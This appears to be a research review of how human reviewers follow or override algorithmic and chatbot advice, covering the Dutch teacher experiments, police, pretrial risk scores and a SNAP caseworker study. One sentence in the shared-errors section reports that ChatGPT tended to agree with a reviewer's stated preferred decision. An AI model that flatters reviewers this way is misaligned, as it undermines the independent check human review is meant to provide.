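The studies could also have missed a moderate difference. If the two groups in Study 1 were equal in size, the 95% interval around the difference extends about five percentage points either way. Participants could have been a third more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the experts without the study detecting it. In Study 2, which was larger, the interval still extends about four points either way.

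Other comparisons of algorithms with experts have had different results. Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2022) found that people trusted algorithmic risk assessments more than human experts' assessments, even after reading that the algorithms did no better than laypeople. *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* describes an experiment in which working recruiters screened CVs with a recommendation from either an algorithm or a human expert. The recruiters said they trusted the human expert more, but their reliance on an inconsistent recommendation from the algorithm did not match this stated trust.

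Alon-Barkat and Busuioc themselves think it is too early to dismiss automation bias. They expect it could become more common as officials get used to these tools and come to trust them. Their participants made decisions about three teachers in a survey, which is very different from approving hundreds of drafts from a system that has seemed reliable all year.

### Evidence printed beside the score

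The researchers printed the evidence against the score next to the score, so participants did not have to look for it. Someone reviewing a drafted refusal letter sees the letter, but the medical report that contradicts it may be on page 40 of the file, and a reviewer who never opens the file won't know there is a conflict.

It helps to split the catch rate into two steps. Let $v$ be the share of wrong drafts for which the reviewer finds the contrary evidence, and $d$ the chance that the reviewer then acts on it. If reviewers approve every wrong draft for which they find nothing, then

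$$q = v\,d.$$

The Dutch experiments give an estimate of about 0.88 for $d$, with $v$ close to 1 by design. If reviewers in an office also acted on the evidence 88% of the time but found it for only three wrong drafts in ten, $q$ would be 0.26. If they found it for one in ten, $q$ would be 0.09, which is close to rubber-stamping. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about omission errors.

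Participants who rejected the score were not necessarily thinking independently. The written evaluation was also advice, and someone who relied on it to choose a teacher may have deferred to whoever wrote it.

### Rejecting a score that is said to be 95% accurate

So far this discussion has treated the score as wrong, but the teachers were invented, so there was no fact about which of them ought to have lost the contract. The experiments measured how often people followed one source over another, but could not measure how often people were right, so we cannot estimate $p$ or $q$ from them.

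Following the score was quite defensible, given the information the researchers provided. Suppose the choice is between two teachers, the score is right 95% of the time, the evaluation is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When the score and the evaluation disagree, the score is right in about 83% of cases. A board would do better to follow the evaluation only if the evaluation were right more than 95% of the time.

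Participants may still have had good reasons to follow the evaluation. They might have doubted that anyone can predict a teacher's performance with 95% accuracy. A written evaluation also gives reasons that a board can assess, and taking away someone's job because of a number might seem unfair. But these are reasons to distrust all scores, right or wrong, and the experiments had no condition that would show the harm in doing so.

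### Teachers with Moroccan and Dutch names

In Study 2, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the name of the teacher the score counted against. When the teacher had a Moroccan name, 12.3% of participants followed the score, compared with 8.6% when the name was Dutch.

The usual explanation is that people need less evidence to accept something they already believe than to reject it. A low score for a teacher from a stereotyped group seems to confirm what some participants expected, so they examine the evaluation that contradicts the score less closely. The same score for a teacher with a Dutch name surprises them, so they take the evaluation more seriously.

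Suppose 1,000 teachers with Moroccan names and 1,000 with Dutch names all have a low score and an evaluation that contradicts it. At the rates in Study 2, the outcomes would be:

| Outcome | Moroccan name (per 1,000) | Dutch name (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| The board follows the score and the teacher loses the contract | 123 | 86 |
| The board sets the score aside | 877 | 914 |

Another 37 teachers with Moroccan names lose their contracts, which makes their risk 43% higher. If all of these scores were wrong, the board would catch 88% of the errors for one group and 91% for the other. Both rates look excellent, and an auditor who saw only the overall rate of 90% would probably commend the board.

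The disparity is even harder to see in the average when the minority is small. If only one in ten teachers had a Moroccan name, the board would follow the score in 9.0% of all cases, compared with 8.6% if it treated everyone as it treats teachers with Dutch names. A difference of 0.4 percentage points would be easy to miss in an annual report.

If the reviewers rubber-stamped the scores, all 2,000 teachers would lose their contracts, whichever group they belonged to. The reviewers instead spare most of them, but they spare a larger share of one group than of the other. So review can prevent a great deal of harm even when adherence is selective, but selective adherence can also introduce discrimination into decisions based on a tool that has none.

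The problem is worse if the tool is already biased. Suppose it wrongly gives a low score to 100 in every 1,000 teachers with Moroccan names and to 50 in every 1,000 with Dutch names. Without review, the first group is twice as likely to lose a contract wrongly. With review at the Study 2 rates, about 12 teachers in the first group and 4 in the second still wrongly lose their contracts. Review prevents most of the wrongful losses in both groups, but a teacher with a Moroccan name is now nearly three times as likely to suffer one. Officials who introduced human review to remedy a discriminatory algorithm might see total errors fall sharply and conclude that review had dealt with the discrimination too.

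In these examples, as in the experiment, reviewers always see the contrary evidence. If a stereotype also affects whether they look for it, the gap could be much larger. Suppose reviewers open the file for 30% of wrong drafts about people with Dutch names and 20% of those about people with Moroccan names, and act on what they find at the Study 2 rates. They would correct about 27% of the errors in the first group and 18% in the second, a gap of roughly 10 points instead of 3.7. No one has measured whether the stereotype affects what reviewers look for in the Dutch case, because the researchers gave every participant the evaluation.

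### How firm the gap in Study 2 is

The gap is statistically significant only on a one-sided test ($p = .042$), which checks for a difference in the predicted direction and ignores the possibility of one in the other. Researchers can reasonably use a one-sided test if they chose the direction beforehand, and a theory about negative stereotypes does predict one. On the more common two-sided test, the $p$-value would be about .08, above the conventional limit of .05. If the two groups were equal in size, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from just below zero to nearly eight percentage points.

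A more serious problem for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about machines is that the overall gap of 3.7 percentage points came mostly from participants who thought human experts had produced the scores. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced them, the rates for the two names were 10.6% and 11.6%, only one point apart. The gap in the human-expert group must therefore have been about six points or more.

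Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no significant difference between the two sources, but the sample was too small to rule one out. With around 225 people for each combination of name and source, the data are consistent with a true gap of either zero or six points among those shown the algorithm's score. At most, Study 2 suggests that people may follow advice selectively. It provides no evidence that they do so more with a machine's advice, and its best estimate is that they do so less.

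Later accounts of the study are often less careful. VU Amsterdam's *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?* summarises the three studies as evidence of selective adherence to algorithms but doesn't mention that the pattern did not appear among civil servants. *Michael is better than Mehmet* says participants were significantly more likely to rely on automation when the algorithm's negative feedback concerned someone from a stereotyped minority. In Study 2, that difference was one point.

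### Civil servants after the childcare benefits scandal

Study 3 repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay their benefits, which drove many into severe debt. It had used a risk-scoring algorithm to help select claims for checking, with nationality as one of the indicators. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

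The civil servants followed the algorithm's score less often than the experts' score. They were also less likely to follow a score against a teacher with a Moroccan name than against one with a Dutch name, the reverse of Study 2. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence was absent, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination and biased algorithms.

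That explanation is plausible, and the lower trust in the algorithm fits the Wharton finding that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err. The officials had read for months about the harm done by another government algorithm, though they had not seen the school board's algorithm make a mistake. If this is why they trusted it less, news about one tool can make people averse to another. This aversion would affect good tools as well as bad ones, because the tax authority's algorithm is no guide to whether a school's scores are accurate.

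But Study 3 differed from Study 2 in its participants as well as its timing. Even before the scandal, civil servants might have responded to the two names differently than the participants in Study 2 did, because of their training or because they are used to justifying decisions. Separating the two explanations would take a sample of civil servants from before the scandal or a sample of the public from after it.

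Some of the officials may also have recognised what the experiment was about. A public employee who has just lived through a national scandal over discrimination can probably guess the purpose of a survey in which a computer gives a low score to a teacher with a Moroccan name. Such a person might be more careful in the survey than at work.

Chance may also have played a part, though it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If civil servants had followed the scores at the same rates as participants in Study 2, an experiment of this size would have failed to detect the gap a little over a quarter of the time, again on a one-sided test, and would have shown a gap in the opposite direction only about 1% of the time. But the true gap in Study 2 may well be smaller than 3.7 points, because results that only just reach significance tend to overstate the effect. A smaller true gap would make a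 reversal by chance more likely.

If awareness of the scandal explains the result, the effect could fade. Officials who join the service ten years later will not have lived through the scandal, and no training course could match its prominence in Dutch politics. The reversed gap is also unequal treatment, because if the scores were wrong, these officials would have missed more errors about teachers with Dutch names.

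### A hiring algorithm with a hidden bias

The closest later test is *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024) by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, who knew of no study of selective adherence to algorithms other than the Dutch one. They used a different design, in which 260 participants chose candidates for two jobs with the help of scores that seemed to come from an algorithm. Participants could edit the scores in two rounds of pre-selection and then ask for changes to the final selection. For some participants, the scores were biased against applicants from an ethnic minority.

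This is closer to ordinary review than the Dutch experiments are, because no evaluation pointed out the problem. Participants had to compare applicants' qualifications with their scores and notice that similarly qualified applicants had received different scores. About 60% of those who saw the biased scores did not notice the bias, even when asked about it directly.

Participants given biased scores nevertheless changed them more than participants given unbiased scores changed theirs, so some may have sensed that individual scores were wrong without seeing the pattern. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many minority applicants got the score they deserved.

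People who relied less on the algorithm were more likely to notice the bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach think this is because editing scores makes people engage with the applicants' details. Noticing a bias may also lead people to edit more. An office could not count on either effect if its reviewers handled one draft at a time, because this kind of bias is visible only when someone compares several cases.

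In the hiring experiment, participants with more negative attitudes towards the minority applicants were more likely to miss the bias. This is the experiment's strongest link to selective adherence, and it addresses whether people notice a problem at all, which the Dutch experiments did not test. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between participants might explain the result.

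The biased scores lowered participants' opinion of this algorithm, but only those who explicitly noticed the bias also thought less of algorithms in general. This fits the suggestion that the childcare benefits scandal made Dutch officials warier of an unrelated tool, since the bias in that case was public knowledge. The result also means that an undetected bias does little to make reviewers more careful with the next system.

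### Whether accountability would help

One possible remedy is to tell reviewers in advance that they will have to justify their decisions. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat planned to test this in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* by repeating their earlier study and randomly assigning some participants to this kind of accountability. Their conference abstract cites research in social psychology and public administration in which accountability improved decisions and reduced bias, but reports no results from the experiment.

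A useful test of accountability would measure the gap between groups as well as the overall rate at which people follow the score. Suppose accountability halved both rates in Study 2, to 6.2% and 4.3%. Fewer teachers would lose their contracts because of a disputed score, but those with Moroccan names would still face a 43% higher risk. Accountability might also lead reviewers to choose whatever is easiest to defend. In some offices that would be the written evidence, and in others the score, because an official who follows an approved tool can blame the tool.

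The experiment would also need to be much larger than the earlier ones. Even if accountability removed the whole 3.7-point gap, researchers would need roughly 8,500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the change on a two-sided test, more than nine times as many as in Study 2. An office that only wanted to check its own reviewers for a gap of this size would still need more than 1,000 disputed drafts from each group, and someone would have to establish which drafts were wrong.

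## Police officers and lay assessors of defendants: following advice that fits a prior view

Reviewers with no prejudice about the person in a file may still favour some drafts because they have already decided what the right answer is. In the Dutch teacher experiments, the researchers varied a name, whereas the experiments in this section concern people who have a view of the case itself before they act on a machine's advice.

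### Police officers and the predicted escape route

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, surveyed 124 Dutch police officers about three invented crimes: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case the offenders had fled, and the officer had to choose which of two places to go to to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, similar to one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places.

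The researchers had learned from interviews which place officers would normally favour. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the offenders to head for the motorway in a fast car. The system randomly recommended either the usual place or the less obvious one, and gave only some officers a short reason. In the robbery case, the reason for choosing the less obvious place was that going there would stop the offenders escaping into the neighbouring town.

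Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were:

| Recommendation | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted officers' usual judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted recommendations about 0.38 points more when they fitted the officers' usual judgment, a statistically significant difference. Giving a reason had no significant effect, though a larger sample might have detected a small one.

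Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought, rather than trusting AI blindly. Their results support a milder claim, since officers' trust in recommendations that contradicted their view was still above the midpoint of the scale.

The evidence on what officers did is weaker than the evidence on trust. Selten and colleagues report that officers were more likely to follow a recommendation they trusted more ($p = .045$), but not how often they followed recommendations that fitted their usual judgment compared with those that went against it. Their regression implies that officers followed about 58% of all recommendations, and were only about two percentage points more likely to follow one they trusted 0.38 points more. Only 132 of the 294 recommendations fitted officers' usual judgment. Even if officers followed all of those, they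 must also have followed nearly a quarter of the other 162 to reach 58%.

Some of those officers may have preferred the less obvious place anyway. The researchers inferred officers' views from the interviews and did not ask each officer to choose before seeing the recommendation. Another group chose without any recommendation, which could have shown what officers prefer unaided, but the researchers left that group out of the analysis because it did not test their hypotheses. Neither place counted as the correct answer, so the survey cannot show whether officers reject wrong advice more often than right advice.

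Other professionals also resist advice that contradicts their views. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which teachers were reluctant to accept AI predictions that clashed with their beliefs about their students. It also cites a study in which psychologists who rated their own expertise highly were more sceptical of AI suggestions that differed from their opinion.

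Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, found something similar in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When a score conflicted with their decision, they rarely changed the decision, explaining that the algorithm relied too much on historical data and had too little information about the context. These objections may well have been right, but they also apply to scores that agree with a caseworker, so raising them only after a disagreement is a poor way to identify incorrect scores.

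### Risk scores for black and white defendants

In the United States, many courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested how such scores influence people's predictions, using 554 participants recruited online. Each participant read descriptions of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would be arrested again or fail to appear in court if released before trial. The descriptions gave the defendant's age, charge, criminal record, race and gender. For 304 of the participants, they also included a score from a statistical model that used the same facts except race and gender.

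The score made people more accurate, but they would have done better by copying it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, people averaged 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, compared with 0.807 for the score alone. The false alarm rate was 17.7% for people without the score, 14.8% for people with it, and 10.1% for the score alone.

For each defendant, Green and Chen compared the average prediction of people who had seen the score with that of people who had not. This gives a measure similar to the weight of advice without asking anyone for a first answer. The average weight was 0.61, about twice the usual figure for human advice, but it depended on the defendant's race when the score was higher than people's unaided prediction:

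| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to a score below the unaided prediction | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Weight given to a score above the unaided prediction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Average rise in predicted risk when the score was higher | 7.5 points | 6.3 points |
| Final prediction higher than the score | 30% | 22% |
| Final prediction lower than the score | 29% | 37% |

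People were therefore more willing to accept a higher risk score for black defendants, and more willing to predict a risk above the score. But a higher score raised the predicted risk by only 1.2 percentage points more for black defendants than for white ones, and that difference was not quite significant when the researchers averaged the predictions for each defendant ($p = .076$).

Defendants' criminal records also contributed to the differences. Participants often raised the predicted risk above the score for defendants with a long record, even though the score already took the record into account, and black defendants in the sample had longer records on average. Once Green and Chen controlled for the record and other characteristics, race was no longer significantly linked to whether participants departed from the score, but it was still significantly linked to how much weight they gave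 to higher scores.

Participants were also poor judges of when to rely on the score. Their ratings of its accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on the 25 defendants they each assessed, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse those predictions tended to be.

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) points out that people recruited online don't represent experts and that in these studies they make only predictions, not decisions. But judges making real decisions also departed from risk scores. When Kentucky began requiring judges to consult the scores in 2011, the scores recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back.

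### A view of the case and a view of the group

These studies involve two kinds of prior view. An officer who expects robbers to take the motorway has a view of the case, while a board member who expects less of teachers with Moroccan names has a view of a group. A stereotype can lead to a view of the case, but either can influence a reviewer without the other. Researchers still often treat the results as examples of one tendency. Selten and colleagues, for instance, say their findings fit with those from the Dutch teacher experiments.

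To isolate the effect of a stereotype, researchers should keep the file and the advice the same and change only the group the person appears to belong to, as the teacher experiments did. Green and Chen used real defendants, who differed in their records as well as their race, so they had to rely on statistical controls to separate the effects of the two.

To isolate the effect of agreement with a person's existing judgment, researchers should record that judgment first and then randomly show advice that agrees or disagrees with it. Selten and colleagues randomised the advice but did not record people's judgments first. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, recorded judgments first but used a real model's predictions, which were more likely to agree with people on some cases than on others.

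Whether advice agrees with a reviewer's existing judgment matters more for human review than stereotypes do, because it can affect every file, even those that reveal nothing about the person's background. Removing names from files can reduce the influence of stereotypes, but reviewers will still form a view from the facts of the case, which have to stay in the file.

### When people and the program make the same mistakes

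Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 103 people to predict whether each of 50 real defendants from Florida would commit another crime within two years. After each prediction, participants saw a computer program's prediction, read that the program was right 68% of the time, and answered again. Their accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 61.6%.

The program agreed with 72% of participants' 5,150 first predictions, which left them no reason to change those. When it disagreed, they adopted its answer in 340 of 1,458 cases, or 23%. They also made 50 changes that went against the program. In total, they changed 390 predictions, or 7.6%, but this rate understates their response to the advice because it includes the predictions the program had agreed with.

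The researchers conclude that lenient advice, which predicted no new crime, had a stronger effect than harsh advice, which predicted one. But participants disagreed with the lenient advice 1,149 times and with the harsh advice only 309 times, so they had many more chances to follow the lenient advice. The published counts imply that when participants disagreed with the advice, they followed it at least 26% of the time if it was harsh and at most 23% if it was lenient.

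Follow-up studies tested whether feedback or money would make people use the advice more. Telling people the true outcome after every case made no detectable difference, though each version of that study had only 20 participants. Paying people for accurate predictions did not increase their use of the advice either, but paying them to follow the program did. An office that paid people to follow the program would be encouraging rubber-stamping.

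Because the task had only two possible answers, one can use the accuracy of the participants and the program, and how often they agreed, to calculate how often both made the same mistake. The program gave wrong advice 1,648 times. In about 1,120 of those cases, or 68%, the participant had already made the same wrong prediction. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened about 40% of the time.

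The likely explanation is that the program and the participants relied on the same few facts about age, charge and criminal record. In three-quarters of its errors, the program predicted that a defendant would not commit another crime, but the defendant did. A record that led the program to make that prediction probably reassured participants as well. The 68% comes from only 16 defendants, so another set of cases could give quite a different figure.

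When the program was wrong, participants were right about 32% of the time before they saw its advice and about 25% of the time afterwards. The advice therefore made them somewhat less likely to catch the program's errors, but they had already made most of the missed errors themselves before seeing it.

### An example with 100 wrong drafts

Suppose an office produces 1,000 drafts, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and each case has two possible answers. The reviewer judges every case first and is right 70% of the time. They approve any draft that agrees with their judgment, and keep their own answer in 70% of disagreements. The table compares what happens when the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the machine's with what happens when 60 of the wrong drafts match the reviewer's own mistaken view:

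| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts that match the reviewer's view | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong drafts the reviewer disagrees with | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 49 | 28 |
| Missed errors | 51 | 72 |
| Right drafts the reviewer disagrees with | 270 | 240 |
| Wrongful overrides | 189 | 168 |
| All errors | 240 | 240 |

In both columns, the reviewer is equally accurate when working alone and equally willing to defer, but catches only 28 wrong drafts when errors are shared, compared with 49 when they are unrelated. When errors are shared, 86% of the reviewer's overrides replace a correct draft with a wrong answer.

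In the 60 cases where a wrong draft matched the reviewer's view, the reviewer considered the case and reached a conclusion before finding that the draft agreed, so they were not rubber-stamping. Telling them to take disagreements more seriously would not catch these errors, even if they then settled every disagreement correctly, because they agreed with all 60 drafts.

An office that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice the problem, because both columns have 240 errors. With shared errors, the reviewer misses 21 more wrong drafts but overrides 21 fewer right ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment with 290 people. Those who used an aid that recommended answers performed as well as those who used one designed to help them examine hypotheses, but they required less evidence before deciding, and their errors were distributed differently.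 Experts were as susceptible to this as novices.

### When agreement is good evidence

Approving a draft because it matches one's own judgment can be reasonable. If two people independently reach the same answer, it is more likely to be right than if only one had reached it. The same applies to a reviewer and a machine, as long as their errors are unrelated.

In the example, 10% of all drafts are wrong. With unrelated errors, the reviewer agrees with 660 drafts, of which 30 are wrong, so agreement reduces the chance of an error to 4.5%. With shared errors, the reviewer agrees with 720 drafts, of which 60 are wrong, so the chance of an error is still 8.3%. If 75 of the 100 wrong drafts matched the reviewer's mistakes, agreement would leave the chance of an error at 10%. If more than 75 matched, the drafts the reviewer agreed with would be wrong more often than average.

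In the Florida cases, the program was right 68% of the time overall and about 70% of the time when a participant's first answer agreed with it. If the program's errors and the participants' errors had been unrelated, the second figure would have been 76%. An office that relied on these participants to confirm the program's predictions would have gained very little from their approval.

Participants had good reason to find agreement reassuring. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time when the program agreed and 36% when it did not. Participants were also about one point more confident, on a seven-point scale, when it agreed. Agreement can therefore give reviewers useful evidence that they are right while being almost useless to an office that wants them to check the program.

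A tool and its reviewer can make related errors for reasons other than relying on the same facts. If a tool learns from an office's past decisions, it may reproduce the habits of the people who now review its drafts. Selten and colleagues warn that officers will not correct an AI error that matches their own bias. A language model may also agree with a reviewer who has told it which decision they favour, as ChatGPT tended to do in the charity experiment. A reviewer who reads the draft before forming a view may simply agree with it.

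Doctors face the same problem when an AI tool gives a second opinion. Rosenbacke, whose experiment Rosbach and colleagues describe, uses the term "false confirmation" for wrong advice that reinforces a wrong judgment. Physicians in that experiment assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. The physicians had already made these mistakes, so the AI did not cause them, but its confirmation removed a reason to reconsider.

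Rosbach and colleagues looked for false confirmation among the 28 pathology experts who estimated tumour cells. When the AI's estimate was close to an expert's own mistaken one, the expert's final answer tended to be closer to the AI's. Some of that link may be automatic, because an expert who ignored the AI and repeated their first answer would also end up close to the AI's estimate. The experts were also more confident when the AI agreed with them. Time pressure made them rely on the AI more but made that reliance depend less on whether the AI agreed with them, perhaps because they had less time to compare its estimate with their own.

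One remedy is to use a tool that makes different mistakes from its reviewers. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested this in experiments with 901 people, who estimated ages from photographs and predicted reoffending and the outcomes of speed dates. The experiments compared equally accurate aids that made different mistakes. One kind was wrong on the cases people found hardest, and another on cases most people got right.

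Accuracy improved slightly more with the aids that made unusual mistakes, although people used less of those aids' potential. Advice from these aids conflicted with people's own judgments more often, which created more chances to correct people's mistakes, but people were less likely to accept any given piece of conflicting advice. People also rated the aids with human-like errors as more accurate and more useful. If an office let its reviewers choose between two equally accurate tools, they might well pick the one whose errors they were less likely to catch.

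## Benefits caseworkers shown chatbot answers of varying accuracy

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments so far to combine professional reviewers, text written by a language model and correct answers to score the results against. The experiment also varied the accuracy of the chatbot's answers, from slightly better than the caseworkers to perfect, so readers can work out how accurate a chatbot must be before people do better with it than without it.

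### A test on food-stamp rules

Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles took a 45-question multiple-choice test about SNAP, the US food-stamp programme. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average. They help people apply for benefits, while government staff decide the claims. The researchers based the questions on errors that auditors often find in SNAP cases, and at least two experts confirmed each answer.

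Each question came with a card describing the client. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer is yes for a client who is over 60 and receives social security, but no for a younger client without a disability.

A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the card and the question. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to every question. Language models had written the suggestions, and the researchers had picked the most helpful correct answer to each question in advance, along with the most plausible wrong answer if they had one. They could set a chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% (24 of the 45 questions) to 100% by choosing which of the two answers to show.

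### The gap between caseworkers and their chatbots

The table gives average scores. The chatbot averages take account of how many people saw each version.

| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers | Average chatbot score | Average caseworker score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | – | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 98% | 76% |

Even the least accurate chatbots raised caseworkers' scores on average, and the most accurate raised them by 27 percentage points. Caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots would have scored 98% if they had copied every suggestion, but they got about 11 of the 45 questions wrong. Their chatbot had made only about one mistake, so about ten of their errors came from rejecting correct suggestions.

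Gosciak and colleagues use the term "AI underreliance plateau" for this pattern, in which people consistently do worse than the AI help available to them. They report that caseworkers start to lag behind the chatbot when it is about 80% accurate, and that the gap is largest above 90%. The gap is also largest on hard questions, where people with a perfect chatbot still scored only 65%.

The gap between the chatbot's accuracy and the caseworkers' can grow without any change in how caseworkers behave, although the word "plateau" suggests that they start behaving differently once a chatbot is good enough. Suppose the chatbot is right with probability $a$, and caseworkers answer correctly with probability $p$ when its suggestion is right and $q$ when it is wrong. If $p$ and $q$ stay fixed, the caseworkers' accuracy, $a\,p + (1-a)\,q$, rises in a straight line as $a$ rises, and reaches only $p$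 when every suggestion is right. For example, caseworkers who always reject a fifth of right suggestions will score 80% with a perfect chatbot.

A straight line fits the results well, with each extra percentage point of chatbot accuracy adding about 0.57 points to caseworkers' scores. Between the last two rows of the table, scores rose by 3 points where the line predicts about 6, but one of those rows has only 17 people, so chance could easily explain the difference. The evidence that scores level off is therefore weak. There is strong evidence that caseworkers scored lower than they would have by copying the chatbot, and this gap starts below 80% chatbot accuracy, since those with the poorest chatbots already scored 6 points less than copying would have given them.

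### Right and wrong suggestions, question by question

The researchers measured the effect of a single suggestion by comparing answers to the 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion. They sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard by how well the control group did on them. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three, as explained below.

| Questions | No suggestion ($b$) | Right suggestion ($p$) | Wrong suggestion ($q$) | Break-even accuracy |
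|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% | 36% |
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Caseworkers missed more than 80% of the wrong suggestions. They would have answered 62% of these questions wrongly without any suggestion, so the wrong suggestions added about 20 percentage points to their error rate.

On hard questions, the control group did no better than the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. Caseworkers knew almost nothing that could have exposed an error on these questions, so asking them to be more careful would not have helped much. On easy questions, most caseworkers knew the answer, but a wrong suggestion still cut their accuracy from 75% to 30%.

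Wrong suggestions were especially damaging on the four test questions whose answers depended on the client's circumstances, such as the one about medical travel. Caseworkers got 33% of these right without a suggestion and 7% with a wrong one. They missed nearly all of the errors even though the relevant facts were on the card beside the question. An office might expect a human reviewer to be particularly good at catching this kind of error, where a rule does not apply to the person in the file.

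### How accurate a chatbot must be to help

A chatbot helps when people are more accurate with it than without it. The break-even point is the chatbot accuracy at which $a\,p + (1-a)\,q$ equals $b$:

$$a^* = \frac{b - q}{p - q}$$

Across all 35 questions, the chatbot has to be right about 36% of the time to help, calculated as (38 − 18.5) / (73 − 18.5). The threshold is 81% for easy questions and 17% for hard ones.

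Suppose a chatbot is right 60% of the time on easy, medium and hard questions alike. At the rates in the table, caseworkers' accuracy would rise from 22% to 46% on hard questions and from 54% to 56% on medium ones, but fall from 75% to 63% on easy ones. The office's average score would rise and clients with unusual problems would get better advice, but the advice on routine questions would be worse than it was without the chatbot.

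The same chatbot could also make one caseworker more accurate and another less accurate. A newcomer, or someone who covers a dozen programmes and rarely deals with food stamps, would find most of these questions hard and would get more of them right with the chatbot. A food-stamp specialist would find many of them easy and might get fewer right. Even a chatbot as accurate as the caseworkers can lower their accuracy. If it were right on 75% of the easy questions, the same as the control group, caseworkers' accuracy would fall to about 71%.

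The break-even figures for easy and hard questions are probably too far apart. Questions counted as easy or hard according to the control group's scores, and no question had more than 31 control answers. Some questions will have counted as easy because a few people guessed well, which inflates $b$ and pushes up the break-even point. Unlucky guesses have the opposite effect on the hard questions. The 81% figure for easy questions is also a rough estimate because it rests on only four questions.

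The straight line through caseworkers' total scores gives a second estimate of about 48%, the chatbot accuracy at which the line crosses the control group's score of 49%. This is higher than the first estimate of 36% because the whole test was easier than the 35 questions. It is an extrapolation, because it lies just below the accuracy of the worst chatbot the researchers tested.

A real chatbot may do less harm on easy questions than the 60% example implies, because it will probably get more of them right. About a third of the test questions were easy, but only 4 of the 35 questions with a wrong suggestion were easy. These counts are a rough guide, since the researchers left out some wrong suggestions to balance the test. If the pattern is typical, wrong suggestions on easy questions are damaging but rare, and chatbots and caseworkers tend to fail on the same questions, as the program and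 the participants did in the Florida reoffending cases.

### Distrust, poor judgment or inattention

Gosciak and colleagues believe that caseworkers failed to follow correct suggestions because they did not trust the chatbot. Consistent with this, caseworkers who thought their chatbot was more accurate scored higher, even after the researchers controlled for its actual accuracy. Every chatbot in the test was right more often than the average unaided caseworker, so caseworkers who followed their chatbot more often usually did better.

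The caseworkers did not seem very distrustful, though. Three-quarters of them rated the suggestions very or extremely helpful. On average, they thought 76% of the suggestions were right, while the true average was 86%. That gap is too small to justify their overrides. Someone who is right half the time alone and thinks the chatbot is right three-quarters of the time should accept every suggestion unless they can spot the bad ones.

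There is little sign that caseworkers could tell good chatbots from poor ones. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and true accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. More than half of the caseworkers with a chatbot had one that was 96% to 100% accurate, which makes a correlation harder to find, but the figure still rules out a strong link. Caseworkers said they had used about 70% of the suggestions. They relied too much on poor chatbots and too little on good ones, and their actual rate of agreement did not differ significantly between the two.

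The control group makes it possible to estimate how well caseworkers could tell right suggestions from wrong ones, with the kind of comparison that *Beyond AI advice* uses. Across the 35 questions:

- Among caseworkers who would have been wrong alone, about 56% reached the right answer when the suggestion was right.
- Among caseworkers who would have been right alone, about 51% gave way when the suggestion was wrong.

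The two figures are almost equal. This would happen if caseworkers could not recognise errors, followed the suggestion about half the time regardless of its quality, and otherwise answered as if they had not seen it. The estimate is approximate and assumes that a wrong suggestion never leads anyone to the right answer.

A habit like this makes the same people rely on suggestions too much in some cases and too little in others. The middle half of participants reported using between 50% and 90% of the suggestions, so most people seem to have used some and ignored others. The averages alone could not show this, because they would also fit a group in which half copied everything and half ignored everything. Some participants agreed more readily than others, and those who had agreed more often earlier in the test were more likely to agree with the next suggestion.

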